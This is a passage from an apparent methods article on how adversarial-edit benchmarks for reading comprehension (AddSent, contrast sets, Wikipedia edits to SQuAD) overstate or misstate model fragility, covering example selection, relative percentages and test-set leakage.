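$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model answers the original text correctly and 0 if not, and $m_i$ is the same for the edited text. If a model loses ten correct answers out of 100 and gains ten others, its accuracy is unchanged but its $U$ is 20. $U$ therefore measures instability that doesn't show up in average accuracy, but it isn't an error rate.

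The large language models were steadier than BERT but still sensitive to many edits. Fluent changes, such as a different sentence structure or a negation, affected the models more than flipped letters did, and larger models improved mainly on superficial edits. Misspellings like "flim", which fooled the character-level network, are therefore probably a poor test of a current classifier. On some tasks, the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were less stable than models that answer without extended reasoning.

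### How choosing the examples changes the result

For SQuAD passages with Wikipedia edits, Wu and colleagues reported falls of up to 28.28%. They kept only questions that at least one older model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, got right on one version of the passage and wrong on the other, so the examples behind that figure were not a typical sample of edits.

Their search also determined which version of a passage to treat as the original. If more models failed on the earlier text than on the later one, the earlier text became the "edited" passage. Some edits are therefore reversed, which always makes the fall in performance larger.

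Choosing examples this way can make accuracy appear to drop even when an edit has no effect. Suppose a model answers questions about each version of a passage correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 questions, it will get about 90 right on the original version and wrong on the edited one. On those 90, its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

The language models in the study were not used to select the passages, so the selection affects their scores less, and only to the extent that they make errors on the same passages as the older models. This overlap shows that some errors carry over to newer systems, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary edit causes an error.

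The percentages are also relative to each model's original accuracy. Falcon-7B, a weak model, had a 28.28% fall, which was a loss of about 9 points, from 32.8% correct to 23.5%. GPT-4o went from 93.2% to 85.9% on one of the two selected sets and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other.

Wu and colleagues also tested edits without selecting for failures, and the losses were much smaller. The older models lost at most 3.06% on SQuAD. Language models lost 3–5% on BoolQ and 0.1–2.4% on HotpotQA. On DROP, one small model lost 10%, but two others improved slightly.

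Among answerable questions that at least one older model failed after the edit, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of cases, compared with 71.5% among those that every model handled successfully. AddSent never changes that sentence, so the two tests target different abilities, and resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

### When the model has already seen the test

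SQuAD's official test set is still private, so nobody could have trained on it for the January 2018 scores. But its development set has been public since 2016 and the AddSent examples since 2017, both with the correct answers. A language model trained on web text may have seen all of them. Wu and colleagues say this may have affected their own results, but they did not measure it. This risk is separate from the careless data splitting that may have affected the ELECTRA study.

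AddSent is badly suited to detecting such leaks because the added sentence never changes the correct answer. A model that remembers "John Elway" from its training can give that answer whatever sentence is added, or without the passage. It doesn't need to have seen SQuAD, since the questions are about facts from Wikipedia. A high AddSent score from a current model could therefore reflect reading comprehension, memorization or both.

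Contrast sets handle leaked answers better, because their edits change the correct answer and a memorized one is then wrong. They have the opposite bias, however. Leaked answers raise the score on the original items but not on the altered ones, so the gap between the two scores looks larger than it would for a model that wasn't trained on the test items.

Researchers could check whether a model is answering from memory by asking the questions without the passages. They could also apply AddSent's rules to new passages about invented people and places, with human checkers as in 2017. A model would then have to take the answer from the text, as BiDAF did, and its score would better measure whether it can tell the right sentence from a near copy.
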